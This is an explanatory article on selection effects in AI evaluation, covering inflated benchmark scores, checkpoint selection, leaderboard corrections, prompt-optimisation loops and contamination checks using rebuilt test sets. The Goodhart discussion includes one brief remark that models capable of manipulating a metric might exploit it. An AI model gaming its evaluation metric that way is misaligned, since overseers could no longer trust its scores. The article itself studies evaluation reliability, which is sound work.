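# Detecting Selection Effects by Comparing Proxy Scores with Held-Out Gold Evaluations

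## What does it mean for a selection score to diverge from its target?

In machine learning, a selection effect arises when developers choose a model because it scored best on a test, and choosing it this way makes the score an unreliable measure of how good the model is. Statisticians have long known that the highest of several imperfect measurements tends to be one whose errors happened to raise it. AI developers constantly choose this way among prompts, finished models, and saved states of a single training run, and they often report the winning score as a description of what they built.

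Suppose a company is training a model to fix software bugs. Over several weeks of training, it saves forty checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. The company wants to release the checkpoint that will fix the most bugs for its customers. It can't try all forty on customers, so it runs each one on a benchmark of 500 programming problems that a script grades, and releases the checkpoint with the highest score.

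In this example, the benchmark score is the proxy score, the measurement the company uses to choose a checkpoint. The target is the quality the proxy stands in for, which is usefulness to customers with broken software. The forty checkpoints are the candidate pool. Selection pressure is how hard the company optimises the score, and it increases as the company compares more candidates or trains more against the score. Every score also depends on a harness, which is the software, prompts and settings the company uses to test a model.

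To find out whether it chose well, the company could pay experienced engineers to try the checkpoints on real faults and judge the repairs. This would be a gold evaluation, a more expensive measurement that is closer to the target and played no part in the choice. It can still be wrong, because engineers make mistakes too. A cheaper check is to use a held-out set, which contains test items the company used for neither training nor selection. Another is to use a fresh test set, which someone writes or collects to match an existing test after the company has fixed its candidates.

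A gold evaluation must play no part in the choice, but this condition is easy to break. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out text segments, and by those metrics a reader would pick the checkpoint from training step 2,200. They released step 2,000 because it alone passed all four of their tests on real workloads. That was probably sensible, but it made the workload tests part of the selection. Measuring how good step 2,000 is would require a further evaluation that nobody had used to choose it.

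*Credit Where It Matters* (2026) trains agents to work through a computer's command line. For each training method, it picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a set of validation tasks. It uses two versions of a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench, only to report how the chosen checkpoints perform.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 training runs and found a median accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. A poor proxy can select a worse checkpoint than simply keeping the last one. When they chose by validation loss, a common measure that rises as the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers, the chosen checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one, which a developer could have kept without any testing.

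### Why a good correlation does not protect the winner

The winner's benchmark score can be misleading even if, among earlier models, those with higher scores did repair more faults. That correlation describes the whole pool of models, while selection takes only the one with the highest score.

The simplest model treats the proxy score as the gold score plus an unrelated error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what gold score to expect at a given proxy score when gold scores and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Writing r for the correlation between proxy and gold across the pool, their formula comes to this:

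expected gold score = mean gold score of the pool + r² × (candidate's proxy score − mean proxy score of the pool)

Suppose a pool of checkpoints averages 70 on both measures, and each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the correlation between the measures is 0.9, a checkpoint with a proxy score of 70 has an expected gold score of 70, but one with a proxy score of 80 has an expected gold score of only 70 + 0.9² × 10, or 78.1. The errors average out across the pool, so the pool averages show no bias, even though the proxy overstates the high scorer's expected gold score by 1.9 points. At a correlation of 0.7, it overstates it by 5.1 points.

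When candidates are compared on a noisy test, the highest score tends to be too high, a bias called the winner's curse. Its size depends heavily on the number of test items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

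In the normal model, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so the top scorer is still the best bet, even though its gold score tends to fall short of its proxy score. This depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error under other distributions. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Among the top proxy scores, a higher score then goes with a lower value of the goal, so selecting more strongly makes the result worse. A correlation computed on ordinary candidates gives little warning of this, because few of them have extreme errors.

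Goodhart's law is the general name for such failures, in which a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms.

- In the regressional form, choosing for a high proxy also chooses for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents).
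- In the extremal form, selection pushes into a region where the relationship that people observed between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In the causal form, the chooser intervenes and thereby breaks the link between proxy and goal, as a teacher does who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- In the adversarial form, another agent with goals of its own exploits the chooser's reliance on the metric.

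The regressional and extremal forms can arise from selection alone, but the causal form requires an intervention. A company that picks among forty finished checkpoints is only selecting, but if it trains its model to raise the benchmark score, it changes the candidates themselves and can break the link between score and usefulness before it compares them. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial form in their experiments because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a metric, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

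There is some direct evidence that selection alone can make a score diverge from its target. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had language-model agents write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. The agents worked against a small test of 15 synthetic cases, and Smith afterwards scored the programs on a fuller benchmark of 53 cases with genomic data. In one run, the score on the fuller benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the small test kept improving. This is the steepest fall in the collection, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens.

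The best run with a minimal prompt scored 0.999 on the proxy test, while the best program that an agent wrote in a single attempt scored 0.869. On the fuller benchmark, the best programs from the two groups scored 0.874 and 0.876, respectively. This failure does not require repeated testing and revising, since Smith reproduced it by picking the top scorers among the single-attempt programs.

### Three parts of a winner's inflation

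Inflation is a candidate's proxy score minus its gold score, with both on the same scale. If the company's winning checkpoint scores 80 on the benchmark and 61 in the engineers' evaluation, its inflation is 19 points. Those points can have different causes, which call for different remedies.

Two hypothetical scores for the same checkpoint help explain the gap. The first comes from a new draw of problems from the same source, which the model was just as likely to have met in training as the old ones. If the checkpoint scores 77 on these, the 3 points it lost were sampling luck, because the original 500 problems happened to suit it. The second score comes from problems of the same kind that the model has certainly never seen, graded by the same script. If the checkpoint scores 70 on these, the 7 points between 77 and 70 are contamination, the effect of having test items or their answers in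 the training data. The remaining 9 points between 70 and the engineers' score of 61 are metric mismatch, which persists on unseen problems because the proxy rewards something other than the target. For example, the script may accept repairs that an engineer would reject.

The parts add up to 19 (3 + 7 + 9) because each step begins at the score where the previous one ended. This split is a bookkeeping convenience, not an established result. The gold evaluation also has errors, which are counted in the mismatch term. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, sampling luck is the simplest case of the regressional form, contamination resembles the teacher who alters the marks, and mismatch can arise in any of the four ways.

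Each check on a selection score isolates some of these parts and leaves others mixed together. Sampling luck is the easiest to isolate. A developer splits the test items at random, chooses the winner on one half and scores it on the other. The two halves are equally likely to have leaked and the same script grades both, so on average the difference between the winner's two scores is luck. When Chang and colleagues did this, the chosen checkpoints beat the last checkpoint of their runs by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and by 0.05 on the other half. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applies the same procedure to the choice of a checkpoint, with 200 random splits of 100 prompts, but there the held-out scores matched the reported ones.

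A fresh test set removes the effects of both luck and contamination, so a drop in score on fresh items doesn't by itself show how much each contributed. A drop can also mean that the new items are harder. Evidence about contamination alone has to come from elsewhere, such as a canary string, a unique marker that test makers put in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data or detect that a model has trained on them. A canary string can provide evidence of whether the test leaked, but not of how much the leak raised the score.

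Expert re-grading keeps the problems and answers fixed and changes only the grading, so it exposes only mismatches between the script's grades and a competent person's. It will not reveal whether the benchmark's problems are unlike the faults that customers have. Tracking proxy and gold scores together across many checkpoints shows how total inflation changes as selection pressure rises, but does not divide it into parts.

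Published figures for inflation are hard to compare because researchers use "gold" to mean different things. Hu and Tang's gold score is accuracy on 600 held-out items, scored by the same rule as the selection items. Their inflation is therefore almost entirely luck, including the luck that builds up when a loop reuses the same items, and by design it contains almost no mismatch. Gao and colleagues' gold score comes from a large reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. That model also supplied the labels for training smaller proxy models. Their gap therefore includes mismatch between the smaller models and the large one but, as they acknowledge, leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

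### Inflation and selection regret

A company that has measured 19 points of inflation knows that announcing a score of 80 would be wrong, but it doesn't yet know whether it released the wrong checkpoint. To find out, it needs the selection regret, which is the highest gold score in the pool minus the gold score of the checkpoint it chose. Suppose the pool held only four checkpoints and the engineers had run the gold evaluation on all of them.

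| Checkpoint | Proxy score | Gold score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| B | 74 | 63 | 11 |
| C | 78 | 64 | 14 |
| D | 80 | 61 | 19 |

The company chose D, whose inflation was 19 points. The average across all four checkpoints was 13.75, so most of D's inflation is common to the pool and only 5.25 points are specific to D. C had the highest gold score, 64, so the regret from choosing D is 64 − 61 = 3 points.

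Regret equals the winner's inflation minus the best candidate's inflation, minus the winner's lead on the proxy, which here is (19 − 14) − (80 − 78) = 3. Any inflation that all candidates share cancels out. If the proxy had overrated every checkpoint by 19 points, the gold scores would have been 52, 55, 59 and 61, so D would have been the right choice and the regret would have been zero. There can also be regret when the winner's score is not inflated. If D had scored 80 on both measures while C scored 78 on the proxy and 83 on gold, the company would still have given up 3 points by choosing D.

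The size of the winner's drop on a gold evaluation therefore does not establish whether it was a good choice. Regret also takes more gold evaluations to measure than inflation does. Inflation requires only the winner's gold score, while regret also requires gold scores for every other candidate that might have been better.

Whether a regret of 3 points is serious depends partly on how much the candidates differ. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints of robot-control models without running the robot, divides regret by the difference between the best and worst checkpoints in the pool. In the example that difference is 64 − 60 = 4, so the normalised regret is 0.75, meaning the company lost three quarters of what it could have gained by choosing the best candidate over the worst. The paper also records whether the truly best checkpoint is among the top K by proxy score. In the example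 the best candidate, C, ranks second by the proxy, so the company would have found it by sending its two highest scorers to the engineers.

### Rank correlation

Studies with many candidates usually summarise the agreement between proxy and gold scores with a rank correlation, which compares how the two scores order the candidates and ignores the sizes of the scores. Both common versions run from −1, when one ordering is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the orderings are identical.

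Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The proxy ranks four checkpoints A, B, C, D from lowest to highest, and the gold evaluation ranks them A, D, B, C. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D and B–C) and disagree on two (B–D and C–D), so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

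Spearman's rho uses the difference between each candidate's two ranks. The proxy ranks of A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their gold ranks are 1, 3, 4 and 2. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares sum to 6. For n candidates without ties, rho is 1 minus six times that sum divided by n(n² − 1), so here it is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

With so few candidates, these numbers are coarse, and a single pair changing from agreement to disagreement lowers tau by 1/3. Rank correlation also counts disagreements anywhere in the ordering, although a developer who releases one checkpoint cares mostly about the top. Suppose the gold scores of A, B, C and D had been 63, 60, 61 and 64. Tau is again 0.33 and rho is again 0.4, but all the disagreement is now among the three checkpoints that were not selected, and D is the right choice with a regret of zero.

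## How much does picking the top scorer inflate its score?

Before collecting new data, a developer can estimate how much luck inflated the winning score. The inflation depends on how noisy each score is, how many candidates the developer compared, how correlated the candidates' errors are, and how much the candidates differ in true quality.

Suppose a company tests 16 checkpoints on the same 500 benchmark problems. Each checkpoint has a true accuracy of 70%, meaning it would solve 70% of an endless supply of such problems. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its sampling error. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points.

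Any single checkpoint is about as likely to score above 70 as below it, but the highest of 16 scores will almost always be above. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected excess is:

expected inflation of the winner = standard error × κ(K)

Here K is the number of candidates, and κ(K) is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates κ is 1.77, so the expected inflation is 2.05 × 1.77, or about 3.6 points. The company would typically announce 73.6% for a checkpoint that solves 70%, even with no contamination and perfect grading. The selection regret would still be zero, because all the checkpoints were equally good.

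Assuming independent errors overstates the inflation for checkpoints from one training run, because they tend to solve the same problems. If the 500 problems happen to be easy, all 16 scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change, so only the error specific to each checkpoint matters for selection. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the specific part is the standard error times √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.6, it falls from 2.05 to 1.30 points, and the expected inflation falls from 3.6 to 2.3 points.

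| Equally good candidates | κ | Expected inflation, independent errors | Expected inflation, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points | 3.3 points |

Inflation rises slowly with the number of candidates, K. Going from 16 to 100 adds only 1.5 points when errors are independent. Using four times as many test items halves every figure in the table. K has to include every candidate that could have won, even those never made public. Some developers tested several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best, so they had already picked a winner before the public ranking began.

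*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) traces the winner's curse to auctions for oil leases, where the bidder who most overestimates a field tends to win it. Smith and Winkler formalised the idea in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse": a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In machine learning, Cawley and Talbot warned in 2010 that model selection can overfit the score it uses and so bias later estimates of performance.

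### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case, adapted from an equation that animal breeders use to predict how much of the chosen parents' superiority their offspring will inherit. Write s for the standard deviation of true ability across the pool and e for the standard deviation of each candidate's own error. If both are normal, then:

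- the winner's expected lead over the pool average is κ(K) × √(s² + e²);
- the genuine share of that lead is s²/(s² + e²);
- the rest, κ(K) × e²/√(s² + e²), is inflation.

Suppose the 16 checkpoints' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.30 points. The winner's score will exceed the pool average by about 4.2 points. True differences account for 4/(4 + 1.69), or 0.70, of that lead, so about 3.0 points are real and 1.2 are luck. When the checkpoints were equally good, the same amount of noise produced 2.3 points of inflation. Real differences between checkpoints therefore reduce the inflation, although the company can now choose the wrong checkpoint and suffer some regret.

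Multiplying the winner's lead by the genuine share is called shrinkage. It is the r² correction from the earlier formula for the expected gold score, applied within one pool. A developer can estimate the share from ordinary test logs. For each pair of candidates, the developer subtracts one's mark from the other's on every item and divides the variance of those differences by twice the number of items. The average of this result over pairs estimates e², and the variance of the candidates' scores minus e² estimates s².

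Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on runs where they also had a held-out score for every candidate. With 16 selection items, the winners' measured leads over their rivals were 5.0 points too large on average. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. Estimates from single runs were still imprecise, however, and the normal model overstated how reliable the winner's lead was when a few candidates scored very badly. Such failures widen the spread of scores across the pool but give little information about the differences between the top candidates.

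Shrinkage also does not correct the shared error. If the test items happened to be easy for every candidate, the pool average is too high, and pulling the winner's score towards that average can't remove the error.

### Correcting a leaderboard

Public leaderboards rank models from many developers, so whoever picks the top scorer may know little about how the candidates differ. Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's inflation directly from the table of results, using an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples m of a benchmark's N tasks.

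1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it. By default m is N to the power 0.9, so for 500 tasks it is 268. Drawing whole rows keeps the errors that models share.
3. Rank the models on the drawn rows. Take the winner's score on those rows and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
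5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), which is 0.73 here, because smaller draws are noisier than the full benchmark. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Each draw simulates the comparison again, treating the published scores as true ability, so we can measure how much luck raises the top score. The same draws give an adjustment for every other rank.

Each bootstrap draw contains fewer tasks than the benchmark because the published scores already include chance error. If two equally good models differ by a point, a full-sized resample treats that point as a real advantage and underestimates how easily the lower-scoring model could have come first. A smaller draw adds enough noise to hide small gaps, but it can also hide real ones. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true accuracies were 10 points apart on 500 tasks. Picking the winner caused almost no inflation, but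 the bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 points on average.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks. It exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14.

A February 2026 snapshot of results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, contained 173 entries, each a model combined with agent software. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the adjustment lowered both by 0.9 points to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

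The resampled rankings also show how secure each position is. Xu and colleagues present them with the score adjustments in a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). For each model, they report a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of its resampled positions, and they put models in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier held 13 entries. The top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the resampled rankings, with ties split.

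The size of that tier depends heavily on the assumptions. Covering 99% of the resampled positions instead of 80% expands it to 29 entries. The 500 issues come from only 12 code repositories, and when Xu and colleagues let all issues from one repository vary together, the tier shrank to four entries. The score adjustment barely changed in that test, but it depends on the size of the draws. For first place alone, before averaging over the tie, the adjustment is 1.12 points at the default size and 1.91 points with draws of 12 tasks. On all 14 benchmarks, the default gave the smallest adjustment of the six sizes they tried. So for a leaderboard with many entries close to the top, 0.9 points is better read as a cautious estimate than as an upper limit.

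Xu and colleagues tested the correction by randomly splitting each benchmark in half 200 times and using one half to both rank the models and calculate the adjustment. Before correction, the top-ranked model's score on that half differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points, but on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. On another 50-task benchmark, the method overcorrected by 1.59 points.

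They also generated 100 artificial leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every model's true accuracy, and compared several corrections.

| Correction | Average error in the winner's score | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap (m = N) | +0.46 points | 1.62 points |
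| Shrinkage (beta-binomial model) | +1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 points | 1.64 points |

The shrinkage method removed only about a fifth of the bias here. It fits a single distribution to all 173 entries, from the weakest to the strongest. It probably removed so little because most of the variation across such a wide field is real, and the method therefore treats the leader's small advantage over its closest rivals as real too. Shrinkage is better suited to a pool of similar candidates, such as rewrites of one prompt.

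For someone reading a single leaderboard, the root-mean-square error in the last column matters more than the average bias. The bootstrap removes most of the average bias, but the root-mean-square error falls only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because correcting for selection cannot remove ordinary sampling error, which only more tasks can reduce. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected inflation to half a point.

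Their correction accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. It applies equally to private benchmarks, because that luck can affect scores even when no questions have leaked. It does not correct for contamination, for developers who adapt their submissions to the benchmark, or for a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

A leaderboard picks one winner from finished models, but many systems for improving prompts and agents pick a winner every round and start the next round from it. Hu and Tang's inflation figures come from such loops.

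In Hu and Tang's main study, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77), or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the runs started and used eight random seeds per setting. They drew the failures from a separate pool so that changing the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation.

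Keeping an edit only when it scores better also adds bias, even with a single candidate. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The edit will appear to help about one time in six, and the loop will then accept it. The measured change in those cases averages about +1 point, which overstates the edit's true effect by about 3 points. Harmful edits were common in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction.

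Hu and Tang checked their formula, adjusted for acceptance, against the edits that the loops accepted in the first round. With 16 items, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. But the formula had large errors in individual settings. On Banking77, for example, the gains were 12.9 points too high, and the formula predicted 7.0. The formula also stops applying after the first round, because it assumes new test items for each decision, while the loops reuse the same ones.

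When items are reused, an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later versions have to beat that score. With 16 items, edits accepted against an instruction that had itself won an earlier round overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points given by the formula for new items. Hu and Tang suggest that the lucky score acts as a hidden threshold, which makes the loop less likely to accept edits but may protect a poor instruction. Their runs are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

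Selection scores could greatly overstate progress. On Banking77, loops with 16 selection items raised their selection scores by 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction on held-out items. A larger selection set improved held-out results in some settings. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but there was no clear benefit on GSM8K.

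One remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting an edit. Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with the greedy rule, which accepts any edit with a measured gain.

- McNemar's test accepts an edit only if its advantage, counted over the items where the old and new instructions differ, would be unlikely by chance. On TREC this gave up 7.4 points of held-out gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
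- A Bayesian rule combines the measured gain with an estimate, from earlier pilot runs, of how often edits help. Its final instructions were on average 2.1 points worse than those of the greedy rule, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best edit on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the greedy rule, a difference that could easily be chance.

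None of the three rules reliably improved a complete run. With 16 items, a rule strict enough to reject lucky edits also rejects many good ones, and splitting the set leaves only eight items for each decision. The rules improved isolated decisions on new items. The failure was in complete runs on small, reused sets and may not extend to larger sets.

The problem also occurs with stronger models and published optimisers. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the gain measured by that score was 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, while the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. When they started GEPA from its own best earlier program, the validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks, while the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

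Yet GEPA's real gains did not grow with more validation items, even with a larger budget. Scoring a program on a small set takes fewer evaluations, so the optimiser could try about ten times as many programs. The small set inflated the reported score far more, but the chosen program was not detectably worse. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore reasonably select on few items, as long as they don't report the selection score as the result.

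Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used and reporting the difference. This also cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Of the unbiased methods they tested, this one needed the fewest evaluations. It takes 128, a tenth as many as a 16-item loop uses to score candidates.

An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain. If one instruction is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the items, the standard error of their measured difference on 64 items is about √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Sixty-four untouched items are therefore enough to detect that a claimed 25-point gain is really about 2, but not to distinguish a 2-point gain from a 2-point loss. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Shrinking every accepted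 gain requires no new items and also removed most of the average bias, but it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings.

### Reporting the procedure instead of the winner

A company that tunes a prompt once and ships it needs to know how good that prompt is, but one that reruns the tuner for each new customer needs to know how good the tuner's output tends to be. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the second quantity as the value of a "tune-then-deploy" procedure: the expected score on a new item when a tuner with a given budget searches on a sample of development items and the company deploys whatever it returns. This score is averaged over new items, possible development samples and the tuner's own randomness, so one lucky prompt cannot dominate it.

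After the search ends, the SIREN method freezes the shortlist of candidates that the tuner kept and tests them on items the tuner never used. It then splits those items in half ten times. In each split, it uses the scores on one half to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half. SIREN reports the mean over the ten splits. For the confidence interval, it randomly reweights the test items many times and recalculates an approximation to the result each time. This accounts for uncertainty in both selection and scoring without rerunning the tuner.

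The proof behind the interval treats the completed search and its shortlist as fixed, so it does not cover the value of the whole procedure, whose shortlist could change if the tuner ran again. The proof also requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top scorer violates this condition because a tiny change in scores can switch the winner. In a controlled simulation by Zhang and colleagues, intervals for the pick-the-top rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time near ties, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth rule.

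That smoothness makes SIREN's estimate harder to interpret. In the main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores running from 0 to 1. If one prompt in a shortlist of ten scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best prompt gets a weight of only about 11%, barely more than an equal share, and the weighted average is 31.1%. A company that ships the best prompt would get 40%, if the scores are accurate. With these settings, SIREN's estimate is close to what the company would get on average by deploying a random prompt from the shortlist.

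In the headline comparison, which used mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and a random-search tuner, the top scorer's result was on average 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's was 0.01 below. But the reference value is for SIREN's own weighting rule, so much of the 3.06-point difference may be the real advantage of deploying the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, across 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget. The average errors were then 0.22 points for the top scorer and 0.24 for SIREN, and each method was right about whether tuning beat the default in 165 of the 176 combinations.

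The winner's curse was evidently small there, with at most ten candidates on a shortlist and more than 1,100 items to compare them on. SIREN's reported figure is appropriate for a company that would deploy candidates in proportion to those weights. A company that ships a single prompt would get a more direct answer by scoring that prompt on untouched items.

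## Do models keep their scores on freshly written tests?

A company can estimate luck from the results it already has, but it needs a fresh test set to find out whether the same 500 problems were in its model's training data. A checkpoint that has learnt to repair software should do about as well on 500 new problems of the same kind, while one that has partly memorised the old problems should do worse.

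The new problems may also just be harder. Researchers guard against this in four steps.

1. They rebuild the test by its original recipe, with the same sources, instructions to writers, filters and grading script.
2. They match its difficulty to that of the old test. People can solve a sample from both, or researchers can run models that finished training before the original test came out.
3. They run the old and new items under one harness, because a changed prompt or time limit can also move a score.
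4. They compare each model's drop with the drop of a reference group that cannot have trained on the old items.

Subtracting the reference group's drop is a difference-in-differences, which economists use to separate a policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the company's winning checkpoint and three models that predate the benchmark get the following scores.

| | Old test | Rebuilt test | Drop |
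|---|---|---|---|
| Winning checkpoint | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Older models (average) | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Difference | | | 10 |

The older models could not have memorized the old test, so their 5-point drop suggests that the rebuilt test is harder. The other 10 points of the checkpoint's drop are the 3 points of luck and 7 of contamination from the earlier breakdown. Subtracting the reference group's drop does not remove the luck, because nobody picked the older models for scoring well on the old test. The company would have to estimate the luck separately and subtract it too.

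The 10-point result is also noisier than either score. With 500 problems in each test and independent errors, its standard error is about 3.3 points. With 30 problems in each, it would be nearly 14 points.

Sorting existing problems by date avoids the work of writing new ones. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a check by Horace He, who found that GPT-4 solved all ten older Codeforces programming problems he tried and none of ten recent ones. That gap is far too large to be luck, but without a reference group, the check can't rule out that the recent problems were harder.

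### Predicting the old score from the new one

Subtracting an average drop assumes that a harder test lowers every model's score by the same number of points. That is often false, and models old enough to serve as references tend to be weak. ConStat, a statistical test by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), does not make this assumption. It works roughly as follows.

1. Score the suspect model and a set of reference models on the original benchmark and on a reference benchmark, such as a rebuilt version.
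2. Fit a smooth curve through the reference models that predicts a model's original score from its score on the reference benchmark.
3. Subtract the suspect's predicted original score from its actual one.
4. Repeat the calculation many times on resampled items and resampled reference models, to see how easily chance could produce an excess of that size.

Suppose reference models that score 60 on the rebuilt test get about 64 on the old one, and those that score 70 get about 73. The company's checkpoint scored 65 on the rebuilt test, so it should score about 68.5 on the old one. It scored 80, an excess of 11.5 points. The null hypothesis is that the true excess is no greater than a threshold chosen beforehand. If that threshold is zero, a small p-value indicates only that there is some inflation, and the excess estimates how much.

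The meaning of the excess depends on the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used rewordings of the original questions, new questions of the same kind, and other benchmarks for the same skill as references. A model that has memorised exact wording should lose points even on rewordings, while one trained on thousands of similar questions might lose points only on a different benchmark.

ConStat can miss contamination that all the models share. If the reference models also trained on the old test, the curve reflects their inflated scores, and the suspect model looks normal by comparison. For a test as old and popular as GSM8K, few current models would make clean references.

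### The early rebuilds

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They followed the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the originals, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

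The order of the models barely changed on the new images, and the better models tended to lose less accuracy. Each point gained on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If a decade of tuning had fitted the models to quirks of the old photographs, the latest gains should have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder.

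Small changes in difficulty had a large effect on scores. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers whether each candidate image showed the labelled object, and used the share who said yes as a measure of how easy the image was. On a new ImageNet test meant to match the original on this measure, models scored about 12 points lower on average than on the original. On another new test, made of the images with the highest agreement, they scored about 2 points higher than on the original.

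The matching had a selection effect of its own. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a share based on about ten workers is noisy, so an image's high share is often partly due to chance, as is the score of a benchmark's winner. The candidates for the new test were less clear on average than the old images, so chance did more to lift them to the required share. After measuring the shares again and correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

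Human scores are also an imperfect way to compare the difficulty of two tests, because tests that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that trained people labelled the old and new ImageNet images equally well.

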